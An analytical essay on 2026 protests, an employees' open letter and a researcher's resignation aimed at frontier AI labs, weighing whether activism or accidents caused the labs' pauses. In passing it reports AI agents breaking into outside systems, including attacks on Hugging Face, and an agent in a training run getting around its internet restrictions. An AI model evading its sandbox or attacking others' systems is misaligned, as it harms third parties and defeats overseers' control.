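On 21 March, Stop the AI Race marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask Amodei, Altman and Musk to promise publicly to stop developing frontier models if every other lab credibly did the same, with independent auditors checking. Trazzi's original request had covered only releases. Trazzi counted nearly 200 marchers, while *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens outside Anthropic. On 11 July, about 400 people took the same demand to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express wrote afterwards that the companies had not directly responded to the group.

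But Anthropic had already come close to the promise. In June, 11 weeks after the first march, it made a conditional statement that resembles the protesters' demand, including the outside checks. Anthropic said what it expected to do but didn't promise to do it.

The protesters then began to make larger demands and to address them to governments. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) describes a march by dozens of people on 17 September. They wanted a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules existed, and they urged employees of both companies to resign. They marched past a conference where Altman and Amodei were speaking and ended at City Hall, where they asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. Trazzi pointed out that the industry's leaders had already asked Washington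 for regulation and been rebuffed.

Several groups protested around Anthropic's share listing. KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026) reports that members of Stop AI sang outside the company's headquarters on 17 November, and that Anthropic didn't immediately answer the station's request for comment. Two days later, on the morning of the listing, more than 100 people gathered there to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Among them was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September and wanted the company to lobby governments and work with its rivals for a complete ban, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

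At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. In New York, protesters outside the Nasdaq demanded a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout if the AI bubble burst. Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'* reports several arrests there too. Africanews' *US* (2026) summarises the San Francisco demands as government regulation, public accountability and lasting human control.

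Anthropic partly agrees with the protesters. It acknowledges in its prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe. Eleven days after the protest, Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day wait and proposed a longer one for the whole industry. These measures would slow recursive self-improvement but wouldn't ban it.

None of these crowds was large enough to hurt a company directly. The biggest had about 400 people, and the later ones were smaller. Blocking an office door for part of a day costs a company of Anthropic's size almost nothing. The marches themselves created hardly any of what Luders calls disruption cost, so they could work only by influencing employees, customers or legislators. David Krueger, who founded the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, doubted that the November protest would sway many of Anthropic's staff, some of whom he thought had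 "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

### The employees' letter

Employees are harder to ignore than marchers because a company depends on their work. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the statement the most important open letter in years, reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that by the next day it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

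The companies gave up nothing by endorsing the signers' request, because the signers made it to Washington. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

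The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, who had defended Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge five months earlier. The letter was unlikely to threaten Amodei, since he had signed it, and it looks more like joint lobbying by the industry's staff and managers than like pressure from one group on the other.

The letter may still be useful to activists. Employees who might one day organise across companies, as Alexander suggests, can now see how many of their counterparts share their worries. But a copy of the launch-day list shows 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures, so nearly a quarter of the signers hid their names, even though the letter demanded nothing from their employers and several of their bosses supported it. Fewer would probably sign a demand for an immediate pause.

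### Coxon's resignation

Coxon asked more of the companies than the letter's signers had. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that when Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, he considered its safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He thought researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

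Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that the researcher urged his peers at all the companies to "call for different conditions". He said that slowing the race might require pacing agreements between rivals or a temporary industry-wide ban on some advances.

Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered questions about Coxon. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, speaking for himself, replied the next day that Coxon was correct about the danger and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

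Three days after Hubinger's reply, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. He proposed an agreement between companies that is close to what Coxon had suggested. Coxon didn't get the ban and was still asking for one in November.

### Which demands succeeded

The table lists the demands roughly in order of how much a company would have to give up, from least to most. "Granted" means that a company did what activists wanted, whatever its reason, and "refused" includes cases where the company didn't respond.

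| Demand | Who made it | Answer by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support government work on tools for pacing | Employees, July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter | Granted |
| Meet a protester and justify the risk | Reichstadter, 2025 | No known public reply | Refused |
| Promise to pause if all rivals do | Trazzi, 2025; marches in March and July 2026 | Looser statements from Hassabis and Anthropic | Granted in part |
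| Agree with rivals on a slower pace | Coxon, September 2026 | Amodei and Altman in favour, with Amodei seeking government support | Promised on conditions |
| Ban recursive self-improvement | Coxon and others, November 2026 | A 14-day wait at Anthropic and a proposed law for a longer one | Granted in part |
| Pause until safeguards and international rules exist | March of 17 September 2026 | Short pauses for the companies' own reasons | Refused |
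| Stop frontier development at once | Reichstadter, 2025 | Development continued | Refused |

Demands that were easy to meet mostly did better than harder ones, as Luders's scheme predicts. The exception is Reichstadter's request for a meeting, which would have taken an hour of Amodei's time. A company may refuse a hunger striker's request because granting it would encourage more hunger strikes. If so, the hunger strike made the request harder to grant, and the same request might have succeeded in an ordinary letter.

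The table leaves out two of Anthropic's most substantial actions, admitting embedded evaluators and postponing a training run. None of these campaigns had asked for either in that form. The marchers wanted auditors to check a joint pause, but they didn't ask any individual company to let auditors in beforehand.

### What caused the concessions

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave activism as its reason for pausing. The Associated Press reported that, after their models broke into outside systems in the summer, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. OpenAI said its wider pause in September was for safety and security work. The Press Trust of India traced that pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic cited security and alignment as its reasons for delaying its next model.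 According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*, the company called the delay proactive and said no specific breach had triggered it.

These explanations don't rule out an influence from activists, because a company that credited protesters would invite more protests. The dates are more helpful.

#### The summer pauses

Coxon can't have caused the summer pauses, because he resigned after OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August and Anthropic announced its own on 31 August. The July march came early enough to have influenced them, but OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on the day of the march, and a break-in at another company is enough to explain why OpenAI stopped to improve its controls.

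The employees' letter is a more plausible cause of the pauses, since they published it before them and after the attack. But Nolan reports that the break-in seems to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies. The break-in may have prompted both the letter and the pauses, in which case the pauses would have happened without the letter.

#### Amodei's September essay

Coxon may well have affected when Amodei published his September essay, which appeared four days after the resignation. Coxon is less likely to have supplied its ideas. Clark and Favaro had called in June for a way to slow down together, Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, and METR had been working inside Anthropic since August. Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks.

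Politicians were becoming interested too. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all". The midterm elections were less than two months away. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

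If he is right, the companies were responding to legislators, but activists could still deserve some credit, since members of Congress noticed Coxon's posts. An activist can influence a company by alarming a senator the company fears, and the company would then be truthful in saying that it acted because of Congress.

#### The autumn measures

The November protests came too late to cause Anthropic's training delay, which the company had disclosed on 26 October. They could have influenced the 14-day wait, which Amodei announced later in November. However, METR had just estimated that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI tools were speeding up the research. That gave Anthropic a reason to wait that was unrelated to the protests.

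Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety and security work is also ambiguous. A company would do this if it wanted better security, but also if it feared more of its researchers would leave, as Coxon did.

Accidents explain the pauses better than activism does. Activists more plausibly influenced what the leaders said in public, because a break-in forces a company to repair its own systems but not to ask its whole industry to slow down.

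### What would show that activists mattered

Internal records would be the best evidence of whether activists influenced the pause. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal emails or board papers from the summer and autumn. Activists would have a much better case if managers discussed resignations or protests when they decided how long to pause. If managers discussed only the faults in their models, the accidents would be enough to explain the decision.

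Comparing companies doesn't settle whether pressure worked. Activists concentrated on Anthropic and OpenAI, and those two companies held back the most work. But they also had the most serious known accidents, and activists chose them partly because their leaders already admitted the danger. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns even though none of the three marches from March to September went to its offices, so companies evidently hold back some work without protests outside their offices.

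Anthropic could also publish its hiring figures. If Amodei is right that recruits care about responsible practices, more of them should have turned down its offers after Coxon's resignation, and fewer after the September essay. A sharp fall in acceptances followed by a recovery would suggest that the resignation hurt the company and that the essay helped repair the damage. Other news in the same week would complicate the comparison, but the figures would still be better evidence than anyone outside Anthropic has now.

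Activists' influence is easier to detect if they ask for something specific before an incident. Nearly anyone might ask a company to be more careful after a break-in, so nobody can tell whose request succeeded. If activists instead ask OpenAI in January to let METR publish without approval, and OpenAI agrees in March without any new incident or legal demand, their request is a much more likely cause.

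### What research on boycotts suggests

There are too few campaigns against AI companies to separate the effect of protest from other influences, but researchers have more cases from other industries. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King examined well over a hundred boycotts of American companies that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. More than a quarter of the targets made at least some concession. Companies were more likely to concede if the boycott attracted a lot of media attention, or if their sales or reputation had already been declining.

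The success rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because newspapers ignore many small campaigns that fail. Even when boycotts reached the national press, most targets conceded nothing. The AI companies' silence toward Reichstadter and the marchers is therefore normal and doesn't show that they are unusually stubborn.

Anthropic looks only partly vulnerable on King's conditions. It gets enormous media attention, and the break-ins may have damaged its reputation for caution. But its revenue is still growing fast, which makes it a harder target for a boycott. Activists might have more success after a bad quarter, but a company short of money would find a pause harder to afford, so they would do better to ask for something inexpensive then.

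King's findings apply less directly to companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Someone who dislikes Anthropic may not know that her bank or airline uses Claude to answer her questions, which makes it harder to boycott than a brand of shoes. Businesses are unlikely to replace a model because a few hundred people marched. OpenAI is more exposed because many individuals use ChatGPT and can cancel their subscriptions. Members of a group called QuitGPT joined the March protest, according to Futurism.

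The finding about media attention should carry over better. Bad publicity reaches recruits, investors and legislators whoever the company's customers are, and Coxon's resignation got far more media attention than any march. But boycotters usually want a company to change only one practice. A demand to stop training frontier models threatens the business itself, so King's success rate is a poor guide to how often companies would agree to it. The rate is more relevant to demands about evaluators or publication.

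Activists can also work through business customers, which King's boycotters often could not do, and one large buyer can matter more than thousands of individuals. A university, a pension fund or a city government could buy AI only from developers that let their evaluators publish what they find. A developer would give up little by agreeing to this condition, and would lose the contract if it refused. The marchers who asked for a state of emergency at San Francisco's City Hall in September could go back and ask the city to adopt such a purchasing rule.
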